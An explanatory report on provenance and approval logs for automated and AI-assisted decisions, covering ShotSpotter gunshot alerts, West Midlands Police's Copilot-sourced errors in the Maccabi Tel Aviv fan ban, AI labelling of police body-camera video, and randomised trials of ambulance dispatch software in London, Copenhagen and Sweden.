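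ShotSpotter sued VICE for defamation and lost. The Delaware court found VICE's statements about the case substantially true, noting that the company had acknowledged in its complaint that the location given to police changed. VICE later added a correction, which SoundThinking published, stating that both reports identified the same junction. The company was right about the coordinates, but the address had changed, as VICE said. A log that recorded the address as derived from the coordinates, which the PROV vocabulary can express, might have settled the matter in minutes.

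The relabelling is harder to judge. The Root's *WTF*, quoting the Associated Press, gives the software's confidence in "firecracker" as 98%. ShotSpotter says the reviewer changed the label to gunshot within a minute of the sound, long before anyone accused Williams. Williams himself said someone had fired a gun, so the reviewer was probably right and the software wrong. The software's 98% confidence in one answer is not evidence that the software was right 98% of the time.

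These fields gave the defence something to question:

| Field | Entry | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| First machine label | Firecracker, 98% confidence | Why did a person overrule it? |
| Edited label | Gunshot, within a minute | What did the reviewer hear, and did anyone influence the decision? |
| Coordinates | The same junction in both reports | Did the estimated location really move? |
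| Street address | The park's address, then the street at the junction | How did the software choose the first address? |
| Known limits | Not designed to detect shots inside a closed vehicle | Can the alert support the prosecution's theory at all? |

The last question did the most damage to the prosecution. The sensors could have detected a shot fired outside the car, but prosecutors claimed the shot came from inside, so they were using the system for something it was not designed to do. The city's contract contained a warning about this, but Williams's lawyer said prosecutors never shared it.

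SoundThinking (2026) takes credit for the outcome, saying that the company warned prosecutors on its own initiative and that the defence had the same recordings but failed to raise the point. Both accounts could be true, because a lawyer could not learn of a limit written in a contract from a recording. The defence had by then challenged the alert's reliability in court. The public accounts don't show how much each step contributed.

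After Williams had spent nearly a year in jail, a judge dismissed the charges in July 2021 at the prosecutors' request, for lack of evidence. In March 2026, WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert* reported that Chicago would pay him $500,000, with no finding that the city was responsible.

The company also points out that police arrested Williams almost three months after the alert, and that the arrest report did not mention the alert. The case therefore shows the risk of reusing an alert for a new purpose, since one that is good enough to send a patrol car to a junction may be far too weak to show who fired, or from where. An alert's limits should be recorded with it so that anyone who uses it later can see them.

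### AI labels on police video

Officers who answer an alert often wear cameras, and software could soon label that footage too. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four AI systems on 27 publicly released recordings, totalling 118 minutes, from British police body-worn cameras. Each system had to list events, such as a handcuffing or the use of a Taser, with start and end times. It also had to transcribe the speech and label the speaker of each line as an officer, a member of the public or someone else.

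Depending on the system, 13.6% to 29.5% of the reported events had no support in the footage. The systems also attributed 27.7% to 47.6% of the spoken lines to the wrong kind of speaker. The best system, the researchers' own, got only 5.7% of the words wrong. A transcript can therefore get nearly every word right and still attribute a suspect's threat to an officer, or an officer's to a suspect.

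"Unsupported", like "unconfirmed", needs careful interpretation. Another AI model judged whether the footage supported each event, and the researchers checked its judgments against human labels for 100 events. People classed 25 of these as unsupported, but only 15 were clearly so, while five had partial support and five were uncertain. The model agreed with the human labels on 96 events, but it judged one of the 25 unsupported events to be supported.

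The test is more useful for showing where errors arise than for estimating how the systems would perform in daily police work, because the sample was small, most recordings came from news outlets, and no police force has used the video systems. The best system scored 64.7% on the study's combined measure of event detection in ordinary body-camera releases, but 49.7% in recordings with mostly shouting or crowd noise. A single average would hide this drop, which matters because people are most likely to dispute what happened at a protest or during a violent arrest.

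In the study, each system described the events, and a second model, GPT-5, then sorted them into fixed categories without seeing the video. GPT-5 could change who had done what to whom. If a man is wrongly labelled as having struck an officer, only the first model's description can show whether that model misread the footage or GPT-5 misread the description. A reviewer can at least check the label against the stretch of video it cites.

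### A record for the trigger

When an alert moves officers, the log should keep the raw signal, the first machine output, every later edit and who made it, and the known error rate. This would apply, for example, if an alert took a patrol car away from a search for a missing child.

| Time | Author | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 23:10:04 | Sensors | Seven sensors detect a bang; system saves 30 seconds of audio on either side |
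| 23:10:09 | Classifier, version 6.3 | Firework, score 0.71; coordinates at Elm Street and 4th Avenue |
| 23:10:38 | Reviewer 27 | Changes label to gunshot, three rounds: "no whistle or crackle" |
| 23:10:52 | Mapping software | Adds nearest street address |
| 23:11:30 | Dispatcher Ortega | Sends Car 12 from the child search |
| 23:24:00 | Car 12 | Ten-minute search by torchlight; no casings, victim or witness |
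| 10:15:00, next day | Engineer Shaw, at a detective's request | Changes three rounds to five |

The dispatcher could rely on the first four entries but not on the last. If the child's parents later ask why the car left, the reviewer can see that the software rated the sound as more likely a firework and that a person overruled it half a minute later. The reviewer might still find the decision reasonable, because three shots near homes could have left someone bleeding and a second car could perhaps have joined the search for the child.

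The saved audio needs to include the time before and after the suspected gunfire. In Rochester, New York, prosecutors accused Silvon Simmons of shooting at police. An employee of the gunshot detection company had changed the label on a sound from helicopter to gunfire at the police's request. The jury heard a redacted recording with five alleged shots, but the company had deleted the audio from before and after the incident under its normal procedures. A judge called the deletion "troubling" and overturned Simmons's conviction. The missing audio might have helped an expert check for the sound of a helicopter.

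The error rate should come from tests in which someone knows what made each sound, and it must be reported with the conditions of the test. Suppose a system sends alerts for 95% of gunshots and 5% of fireworks. On a night with 20 gunshots and 80 fireworks, it sends 19 true alerts and 4 false ones, so 83% are true. On a holiday with 20 gunshots and 2,000 fireworks, it sends 19 true alerts and 100 false ones, so only 16% are true. The sensors are equally accurate on both nights, but a commander should think harder on the second before diverting officers from a search for a missing child.

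Alerts also affect decisions about people nearby. The Chicago inspector general reviewed a sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter and found some in which officers cited the number of past alerts in an area as part of their reason for a stop or search. If the classifier also uses nearby alerts, the same history counts twice, once in the label and once in the officer's suspicion. An officer who can see which earlier alerts police confirmed is less likely to make that mistake.

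### Who can see the log

Defendants need to know that a record exists before they can use it. The MacArthur Justice Center says that Chicago officers did not have to tell people that an alert had prompted a stop. The city's records also often made it hard to link a stop to an alert. The inspector general matched 1,056 alerts to stop reports by event number, but found another 1,366 reports that mentioned ShotSpotter without a matching number. In about 80% of the matches, officers had entered only the last five digits of the ten-digit number, and the auditors had to reconstruct the rest.

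Mustafa and Husain describe the same imbalance for AI labels on video. The police hold the footage, the outputs and the logs, while defendants, witnesses and complainants see them only through disclosure. To contest a label, a person must know that software produced it. They also need the stretch of footage it refers to, the model version, the output log, and the error rates for similar recordings. Mustafa and Husain did not test whether people could use this material, and a lawyer with little time or money might struggle to do so.

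Privacy complicates access to the sound recordings because microphones that detect gunshots can also pick up voices. New York University's Policing Project audited the privacy risk and judged it relatively limited but, according to the New York City Comptroller, recommended storing less audio and refusing requests and subpoenas for it. The company says it adopted the recommendations. It also withholds the exact positions of its sensors from the New York police, and a defence expert cannot repeat the location calculation without those positions.

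A court could reduce the conflict by letting an expert independent of the police and the company check the result, using the sensor positions and a short section of audio under a confidentiality order. That would protect most conversations and keep the sensor map private. It would work only if the company saved the audio in time, so every alert that moves officers should automatically include an instruction to preserve it.

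## West Midlands Police and the football fan ban: evidence that could not be traced

Aston Villa, a Birmingham club, were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. West Midlands Police first planned to accommodate the visiting supporters, then recommended excluding them. The force had no recording of the conversation that most influenced this change. Some of the evidence it gave for the recommendation was false, and some of that false evidence came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that answers questions and drafts text.

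No software proposed the ban, and commanders had weeks to plan rather than minutes. The case is mainly relevant to the trigger for a change of plan: where each claim came from, who altered it, and whether commanders had it before they made up their minds.

### How the plan changed

Birmingham City Council convened a safety advisory group (SAG), a panel that advises on the safety of events at sports grounds. The police told the group which option they preferred, and its chair then advised Aston Villa to give Maccabi supporters no tickets.

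The most detailed account of the police's evidence is a preliminary one. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, wrote to the Home Secretary on 14 January as chief inspector of constabulary, after 20 interviews, and warned that his views might change. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs, followed in February. It drew partly on a January hearing, transcribed in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Between them they give this sequence:

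| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Early September | The force receives intelligence that some local people plan to arm themselves |
| 1 October | A chief inspector speaks by video to Dutch commanders who policed a Maccabi match in Amsterdam |
| 7 October | The silver commander briefs the SAG orally; the minutes record a preference for no away fans |
| 9 October | The SAG's chair asks for a clearer rationale; the chief inspector emails his account of the Dutch meeting |
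| 10 October | The gold commander sends the chair a letter with inaccurate claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The force briefs the SAG again, and the SAG advises a ban on away fans |
| 17 October | A new gold commander takes over |
| 24 October | The SAG reconsiders, using a written report from the silver commander that contains further errors |
| 6 November | The match takes place without Maccabi supporters |

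The force appears to have changed its mind between 1 and 7 October. Mark Roberts, the national police lead for football, told MPs that the force had been planning to host the supporters until the Dutch meeting, which was the tipping point according to his review of the case. Six days after that meeting, the police told the SAG that they preferred a ban. The letter and the written report came later. It is reasonable to write a fuller justification when a chair asks for one, but unless the original reasons are on file, nobody can tell them apart from reasons added later.

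It is also unclear whom a replan record should name as the approver. The local police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force, insisted that the ban was not the force's decision. The Home Affairs Committee found that police input was the main influence on the decision, and Cooke concluded that the force had argued so emphatically that the group had little or no option but to agree. A fair record would need separate entries for the commander who chose the recommendation and the chair who acted on it. It would also need to show what each gold commander had read. Assistant Chief Constable Mike O'Hara, who took over on 17 October, told MPs that he probably first saw the chair's request for a clearer rationale in November or December.

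### A meeting with no surviving notes

The Dutch commanders had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in November 2024, which led to serious disorder in Amsterdam. They spoke to the chief inspector in English, and nobody recorded the meeting or took minutes. He told MPs it was a conversation between trusted peers, and that he holds such conversations because they are honest and candid. He briefed the silver commander orally that night and the gold commander the next day. He turned his handwritten notes into an email and threw the notes away. Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

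The chief inspector sent the email eight days after the meeting, on the same day that the SAG's chair asked for a clearer rationale. Nobody has shown that the request affected what he wrote. A reviewer could have settled this by comparing the email with the handwritten notes line by line, although the comparison would not have revealed whether he had misheard something.

West Midlands Police placed great weight on a comment that the Dutch police would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police agree that they said this, but they told the Home Affairs Committee that the reason was the confrontation between Maccabi supporters and local people, not just the supporters' behaviour. The difference matters because excluding the supporters would remove trouble that they alone caused, but if two groups had clashed, keeping them apart might also have worked.

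Recording a call with colleagues abroad can make them less candid, which is a valid reason not to record it. A simpler safeguard would have been to send the Dutch commanders a one-page summary that evening and ask them to correct it. Their reply would have put an agreed account on record before anyone had a ban to defend.

The SAG did record its meetings, and the recordings settled a similar dispute. According to the minutes of 7 October, the police preferred a ban "in the absence of intelligence". MPs suspected from this that nobody had mentioned the Dutch account. The chief inspector replied that "intelligence" in policing means only information that someone has assessed and made fit to act on. The recording showed that officers had described the events in Amsterdam. Cooke found the silver commander's briefing that day materially accurate, apart from a colleague's statement about how many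 Palestinian flags were burned.

### The match that never took place

In the report of 24 October, the silver commander wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that someone had first searched the national football intelligence system and found nothing relevant. Roberts confirmed that the system held no reports of incidents involving Maccabi in Britain, although the club had played there. Because police normally file a report if anything notable happens, the empty result suggested that earlier visits had passed without much trouble. But someone treated it as a gap rather than as evidence, and looked elsewhere.

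Copilot supplied an opponent, a competition and an exact date. Such details make a claim look checked, but a chatbot can invent a fixture as fluently as it describes a real one. Anyone who looked up West Ham's results for that day would have found the mistake. The members of the SAG had little reason to do so, because the sentence came from a police commander and they apparently did not know that a chatbot had produced it.

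The force took another six weeks to give MPs the right source. On 1 December, Guildford told them the match came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he said, "We do not use AI," and attributed the match to one person's Google search. O'Hara also told the MPs that nobody had used AI. Guildford had given the inspectors the same assurance, but another interviewee clearly told them that the source was Copilot and called the match "an AI hallucination". On 12 January, Guildford wrote to the MPs to correct his evidence and apologise. He said he had honestly believed his earlier answer, which was based on advice.

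The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. But others in the force knew by then, and the MPs criticised him for not finding out after they had asked about AI in December. They also saw evidence suggesting that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. Guildford has since retired.

A source note beside the sentence could have prevented this confusion, but only if it was specific. O'Hara pointed out that police guidance encourages "open source research", meaning searches of publicly available material. That phrase would have accurately described the Copilot search but hidden the problem. The note should name the tool and include the question, the full answer, the time and the page someone used to confirm the answer, which nobody could have provided for the West Ham match.

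### From 1,200 officers to 5,000

Accounts differ on how many officers the Dutch police deployed for the Ajax match. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had deployed 1,200. West Midlands Police recorded them as saying about 2,000, and the gold commander used that figure in the letter of 10 October. Two weeks later, the silver commander's report gave the number as 5,000 "over a number of days".

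The last figure could be a rough estimate or a number wrongly carried over from a different match, and readers could not tell which from the figure alone. Guildford called it a professional assumption about the whole operation and admitted that the force had not checked it with Amsterdam. The Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers at the October meeting, but in connection with a match in Paris involving Israel's national team.

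An estimate would have been acceptable if the report had shown how it was calculated. Suppose 2,000 officers worked on the day of the match and 1,000 on each of three other days. That makes 5,000 shifts, but perhaps only 2,000 people, because many would have worked more than once. One line of arithmetic would have let the SAG's members see this, and the document's version history would show who replaced 2,000 with 5,000.

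Cooke found that several other claims in the written report went beyond the evidence:

| Claim in the report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| More than 200 Israeli fans had links to the Israeli military | The author had merged several sources and presented the result as fact |
| Between 500 and 600 Maccabi fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals; there was no significant disorder outside the city centre, and Muslim residential areas are generally outside it |
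| They tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police described one flag pulled down; official reports list three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver; people also damaged other taxis |
| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
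| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer had hearing loss |

The claim about the river reverses what happened. In the letter of 10 October, the gold commander wrote that "people were thrown into the river", which does not identify the attackers. By 24 October, the report named Maccabi supporters as the attackers and the public as the victims. If the force had kept the Dutch account with each draft, a reviewer could have seen which draft swapped the attackers and the victims.

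### Which evidence came before the decision

Cooke places the invented match in the report of 24 October, eight days after the SAG had advised excluding the supporters. That report therefore cannot have caused the advice, and the dates do not support the simple conclusion that a chatbot got the supporters banned.

Copilot may still have had an earlier influence. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. It found that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search, but did not say exactly which claims. One of the letter's claims, the figure of 2,000 officers, also appears in the force's own record of what the Dutch police said. Officers did not repeat the letter's errors in their briefing on 16 October, but Cooke thinks the commanders would have had them in mind when they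 decided what to recommend.

The IOPC says that the report of 24 October underpinned the ban. This seems to contradict Cooke's order of events, but the two can be reconciled. The SAG's chair had said that the group would use the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue", so the report could help to explain why the ban stayed in place, although it cannot explain the original advice.

The most useful missing fact is when someone first asked Copilot. O'Hara told MPs that the force's open-source research had gone to the first gold meeting, while it was still planning to receive the supporters. If that research included the search for past matches, commanders may have heard about the West Ham match before they spoke to the Dutch police, weeks before it reached the SAG. A log of the query would narrow the possibilities:

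| Date of the search | What its results could have influenced |
|---|---|
| Before the SAG met on 7 October | The force's change of mind, and everything after it |
| Between the meetings of 7 and 16 October | The SAG's advice to exclude the supporters, but not the preference that the police had already stated |
| After the meeting of 16 October | Only the decision to keep the ban |

The search behind the letter of 10 October must belong in one of the first two rows. The West Ham search could belong in any row, so each search needs its own date.

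A date shows only that the information was available. To judge its influence, a reviewer would also need to know which commanders read it and what they thought beforehand. A short entry made when the change happened would supply much of this. On 3 October, for example, the gold commander might have written: "Now leaning towards no away fans. Reasons: Dutch police account of 1 October, local threats. Still to check: who attacked whom." Any claim that arrived later would have a later date, and the entry's last line would have reminded someone to check the story about the river.

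### What a better log would have prevented

Cooke found that some material in the written report had not passed through the force's dedicated intelligence structure. The bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. As a result, the force did not properly validate everything it relied on. The report also contained sensitive intelligence that the force should have redacted, and someone later leaked it to the media.

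An ordinary log would have recorded this omission but not prevented it. To prevent it, the software would have to block a report from being released until an intelligence officer had checked every claim. Such a rule is dangerous in a flood rescue but suits a football match two weeks away, though a commander would still need a way to send an urgent warning.

Late records are harder to fix. The inspectors received no evidence of contemporaneous notes for a number of key documents, and found that officers had written records long after the events. Automatic time stamps would have shown the delay, and a supervisor could have acted on it, but software cannot supply reasons that nobody wrote down.

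A record of sources would also have corrected the force's account of whom it had consulted. Before the ban, it spoke to the Community Security Trust, a national Jewish charity, whose representative warned that he did not speak for the local community. Officers nevertheless told the SAG on 7 October that Jewish community groups in Birmingham had raised concerns. The force's assessment of the effect on local communities included synagogue leaders' worries without noting that the force had heard them second-hand. O'Hara later apologised for telling MPs that local Jewish representatives had supported the ban. The trust's representative had said that a ban would not be well received.

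Cooke's most serious criticism is of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks. He concluded that it affected both the content of the force's assessments and how strongly the force presented them. The errors in the written report fit this conclusion. Apart from the invented match, Cooke listed seven, and all of them made the disorder or the supporters' part in it look worse. This pattern does not prove bias. The chance of it would be 1 in 128 if the errors were independent and equally likely to go either way, but the same people wrote the report, so the errors were not independent, and one Copilot answer may have produced several of them. Cooke may also have left out errors in the other direction. Even so, a reviewer should always check whether mistakes favour one conclusion.

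A log makes such a pattern easier to see, but it would not have prevented the bias, because an officer can give an accurate source for every claim and still leave out evidence that does not fit. The Home Affairs Committee found that the force had played down the threat from local people, despite the intelligence it received in September. Cooke was less critical of the oral briefings, whose recordings showed that the police had also considered wider protests. He found no evidence that antisemitism or malign intent had influenced the officers.

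A better safeguard would be to require an entry for the strongest evidence against the proposal and name someone to argue that side. The force should also keep the wording of any question it puts to a chatbot. Someone who asks "What violence did Maccabi fans commit in Amsterdam?" will probably get a more one-sided answer than someone who asks "Who attacked whom in Amsterdam?" The saved wording would help a reviewer judge whether any bias came from the software or the person using it.

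### The conduct investigation

The IOPC opened an investigation in January 2026. On 26 August, after examining more than 600 pieces of evidence, it announced that it was investigating the conduct of five people. It has told three of them (Guildford, a senior serving officer and a staff member) that they may have committed gross misconduct. It is investigating the other two, both senior officers, for possible misconduct.

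The notices do not necessarily mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow. The IOPC alleges that Guildford may have had oversight of the written report and failed to ensure that it was properly scrutinised. The senior officer allegedly failed to ensure that the report was accurate and may have mishandled sensitive intelligence. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The allegations against the other two officers include a lack of balance in how they referred to Maccabi supporters.

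An approval record would help to test several of these allegations. "Oversight" could mean that Guildford read a full draft, received a summary, or knew only that a report was coming. A record of who opened which version would help to show which of these happened. The approval record could also protect the staff member if it showed, for example, that they had labelled the match "from Copilot, unchecked" and someone else had removed the label.

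### When AI writes the decision record

A separate case concerns AI use in the decision log. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), citing the BBC, reported in October that the IOPC was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective. The detective allegedly used Copilot in criminal cases to draw up policy decisions, assess and manage risk, and write justifications for decisions they had made. They also allegedly entered sensitive operational and personal information into Copilot.

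Derbyshire had approved Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers did not enter operational, sensitive or personal data. The force referred the detective to the IOPC on 23 June 2026 after an internal review. The IOPC's inquiry began in August and covers May 2025 to June 2026. The detective has received a gross misconduct notice, but the IOPC has made no finding.

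The allegations differ from those in a criminal investigation that Derbyshire police had announced by mid-June. That investigation concerns an officer's alleged use of AI to create evidential material in several cases, according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026).

If the detective did what is alleged, that undermines the main purpose of a decision log. Courts and inquiries read the reasons in it as evidence of what the officer thought at the time. Copilot can produce a balanced paragraph on threat, powers and options for almost any decision, including one made on a hunch. The entry could have the right date and follow the national decision model, yet give no evidence of the officer's thinking.

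Some help with writing is harmless. A loggist already writes down a commander's spoken reasons, and software could do the same if the force kept the audio. It matters whether the officer had the reasons before the software wrote them down, and saved prompts would often show this. An officer who typed "Tidy up these notes" had probably already given reasons. "Give me reasons for not arresting him" suggests that the officer decided before having reasons, while "Should I arrest him?" suggests that Copilot may have helped to make the decision. The log alone might not show the difference, because all three prompts could produce the same paragraph.

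## Emergency dispatch software: what a human approval shows

An approval in dispatch software is usually a single click. A reviewer can learn even less about a person's reasons from it than from a paragraph that Copilot may have drafted. Ambulance and fire control rooms are good places to study what such an approval shows, because their staff accept or reject a program's suggestions throughout every shift. Researchers have also tested two such programs in randomised trials.

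### The London Ambulance Service in October 1992

The London Ambulance Service switched fully to a new computer-aided dispatch system at 07:00 on 26 October 1992. As calls increased during the day, ambulances arrived late, several sometimes went to the same incident, and the average wait for someone to answer the phone peaked at about ten minutes. The service went back to a partly manual method the next afternoon.

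South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) found that neither day had been unusually busy and that the software had mostly worked as its designers intended. But by design it relied on near-perfect information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. Crews reported their status by pressing buttons on an in-vehicle terminal. Radio black spots and congestion blocked some of these messages. Some crews pressed the wrong button or none, and others took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to.

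Suppose an ambulance two minutes from a patient has finished its last job, but the status update never reaches the dispatch program. The program still lists that ambulance as busy and sends one from ten minutes away. The second ambulance is then away from its own area when someone there calls, so that patient waits longer too.

Missing messages also created unnecessary work. If a crew had not pressed its buttons in the expected order, the program put the call back on the waiting list, even though an ambulance was already dealing with it. The program also generated exception messages to warn staff that something needed correcting. Uncorrected exceptions produced more exceptions, and the growing queue slowed the system. Older messages scrolled off the top of the screen, so staff could easily miss them. At one stage someone cleared the queue to speed the system up, which probably left more incidents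 without an ambulance. People also rang again to ask where their ambulance was, so new calls took longer to answer.

In the preceding months, staff had worked around the same faults. They had paper copies of each call, and each of three divisions had an allocator working with a radio operator. They could correct a vehicle's status by hand and override a poor suggestion. On 26 October, managers removed the paper, rearranged the room, separated the allocators from the radio operators, and decided to use only the program's proposed allocations. They also told staff to keep voice radio to a minimum. More electronic messages then reached the crews, but staff lost the conversations in which they would have noticed that two ambulances were heading for one address.

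News reports blamed the breakdown for patients' deaths. The inquiry asked the media to make clear that no coroner's court had concluded that a late ambulance caused a death.

A log of approvals from that day would have been misleading. It would have shown allocators agreeing with the program almost every time, because management had decided that they should. Even a genuine approval might have had no effect. Clicking on an ambulance reserved it so that nobody else could use it, and one allocator reportedly reserved ambulances without sending the crews anywhere. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the person could have refused and whether an order followed the click.

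### What dispatchers see and what they must explain

Dispatch programs still recommend units, and control rooms now warn staff about relying on the programs. The South East Coast Ambulance Service (SECAmb), in England, uses software that suggests ambulances and can automatically allocate them to Category 1 calls, the most urgent. SECAmb's *Dispatch Standard Operating Procedure* (2026) tells dispatchers to review and amend the automatic allocations and not to "click and forget". It also tells them to check suggestions against the map and consider asking crews for an arrival time, because traffic and weather can make the program's estimate wrong.

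The procedure requires a dispatcher who holds back from assigning a call to explain why in the notes. A team leader who overrides a dispatch decision must have a clear reason recorded there, and any disagreement goes to a manager for immediate review. Because these notes explain departures from the usual course, they are likely to contain more detail about a delay or a disagreement than about a suggestion that everyone accepted.

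CONFIRE, an agency that dispatches fire and ambulance crews in California, has a more structured override log. When a caller's symptoms seem minor, its software prompts the dispatcher to transfer the call to a nurse instead of sending a standard response. A dispatcher who bypasses the prompt must choose a reason from a fixed list. In April, during the nurse line's staffed hours, dispatchers recorded a reason 648 times, and in 524 of those cases the reason was that no nurse was available (CONFIRE, 2026). Most of these overrides therefore reflected a staff shortage rather than disagreement with the software.

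A fixed list makes reasons easy to count but can distort them. CONFIRE's list has two overlapping entries for children without an adult and two for remote locations. The agency acknowledges that the list may not cover every situation, so dispatchers have to pick the closest match. A short optional note beside the menu would let them record a reason that doesn't fit the list.

Dispatchers make some important decisions without pressing an approval button. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) describes the Welsh desk that sends specialist teams to the most seriously ill and injured patients. Two people watch a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day and send a team to about 15. Each has at least four screens, a tablet, a telephone and a radio. Over 22 hours of structured observation, the researchers recorded an interaction every two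 minutes on average, most often between the two colleagues.

The first decision on this desk is whether to open a call. Clicking a call in the list opens its "sequence of events", which combines automatic entries with the call-taker's typed description. Wilson and colleagues consider this decision the most promising place for AI assistance, which the desk does not yet have. A program that moved some calls up the list could influence staff long before anyone approved a dispatch. If staff then missed a patient further down, the log would contain no rejected proposal, so a reviewer would need the order of the list at the time and a record of which calls staff opened.

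### The Copenhagen trial

Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested whether a machine alert would help dispatchers recognise cardiac arrest over the phone. Early recognition lets the dispatcher tell the caller how to start chest compressions. The trial, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), ran from September 2018 to December 2019. It used a model that analysed call audio and recalculated the probability of an arrest every second. If the probability passed a threshold, the system randomly displayed or suppressed an alert.

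The main comparison covered 654 calls in which the model had suspected an arrest and the national register later confirmed one:

| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time from alert, or suppressed alert, to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |

The difference in recognition was not statistically significant (P = 0.15), but the alert may still have helped. A standard calculation from these figures gives a range from about 2 percentage points worse with the alert to 7 points better. Dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the largest possible improvement was 9.5 points, less than the 10 points the trial was designed to detect.

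The model nevertheless detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, identifying 85.0% of the 1,110 confirmed cases in the calls it processed, against 77.5% for dispatchers. The main comparison left out the arrests that the model had missed, and the remaining ones were probably easier for people to recognise too, which would explain why the dispatchers did so much better in the trial groups than overall.

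False alarms may also explain the result. Only 17.8% of the model's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of dispatchers' own suspicions. Cardiac arrests are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate produced more false alerts than true ones. Out of 169,049 calls, the model caught about 940 cardiac arrests and wrongly flagged more than 4,300 other calls, about 2.6% of those without an arrest. A dispatcher who had seen more than four false alerts for every true one had some reason to trust the caller's words over the alert.

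Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not complied with the alerts, and suggested better training and fewer false alarms. They also estimated that, with full compliance, dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Whether this is acceptable may depend on whether a service has spare ambulances or patients already waiting.

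The researchers could make these estimates because the system stored the time of every alert, including those the dispatcher ignored or never saw. The suppressed alerts are especially useful for interpreting a log. If an entry shows an alert at 01:23 and recognition of an arrest at 01:43, the alert may not have prompted the dispatcher, because on average dispatchers recognised arrests almost as quickly when the alert was suppressed.

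### Choosing between waiting patients in Sweden

A newer trial found that advice did change dispatchers' choices. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied two Swedish control rooms from 2021 to 2024, looking at moments when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In half of the cases, chosen at random, the software marked the patient it rated at highest risk, in red if its confidence was high and orange if it was low. The dispatcher then spoke to the nurses who had taken the calls and decided where to send the ambulance.

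The researchers counted a choice as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, or to one who tied for worst. Across 1,245 such choices, dispatchers were correct 68.3% of the time with the advice and 62.5% without it. Random choices would have been correct 55.7% of the time. The result was only just statistically significant (P = 0.047), and the researchers warn that it could fall on either side of the significance threshold depending on the random starting point used to fill in missing vital signs.

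Dispatchers followed the advice in 80.9% of cases when they saw it, and chose the same patient as the software in 54.0% of cases when they did not. In a log of 100 decisions made with the advice on screen, about 81 would therefore be acceptances, but dispatchers would have made roughly 54 matching choices anyway. The advice accounts for the other 27 or so, and the log entries would not show which ones those were.

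The colours had little effect in this trial. Dispatchers followed 81.7% of high-confidence recommendations and 80.3% of low-confidence ones, although the high-confidence ones were correct more often (78.5% of cases, compared with 67.4%). Displaying uncertainty may therefore not make approvals more careful. An approval record can prove that the orange mark was on the screen, but not that it affected the dispatcher's decision.

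Dispatchers also decided faster with the advice. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds, compared with 202 seconds without the advice. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Faster decisions could mean that staff agreed sooner on a sensible choice or that they discussed the patients less. The two timestamps are not enough to tell which happened, but a recording of the conversation with the nurses could show it.

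Some dispatchers also appear to have repeated requests to get the advice. The researchers excluded 350 attempts after which dispatchers compared the same patients again without first sending an ambulance, and 200 of those attempts had been assigned to the group without advice. A log that kept only the final request would omit these earlier attempts. The same problem could arise if a commander kept requesting new routes from a planning program until it proposed the one they preferred.

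Evidence on this kind of software remains scarce. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a 2026 review, classified only five studies as concerning dispatch decisions, only one of them a randomised trial. Both trials described here involved medical staff, not police commanders choosing between search areas.

### Automation bias and routine approval

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. People can show this bias without being lazy or trusting the machine blindly. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, cite research in which people accepted an AI recommendation when checking it would have taken more effort than relying on it. They also warn that people who are constantly asked for approval can become used to the requests and consent superficially. A dispatcher who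 has just accepted 60 sensible suggestions has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers seem to have relied on the model too little. In the Swedish trial, by contrast, they largely ignored the difference between strong and weak advice, which is consistent with automation bias. But they also overrode the model's advice in about 19 of every 100 decisions, and Spangler and colleagues estimate that following it every time would have raised correct choices from 68.3% to 72.2%. Telling staff to be more sceptical could therefore make decisions worse if it leads them to reject good advice.

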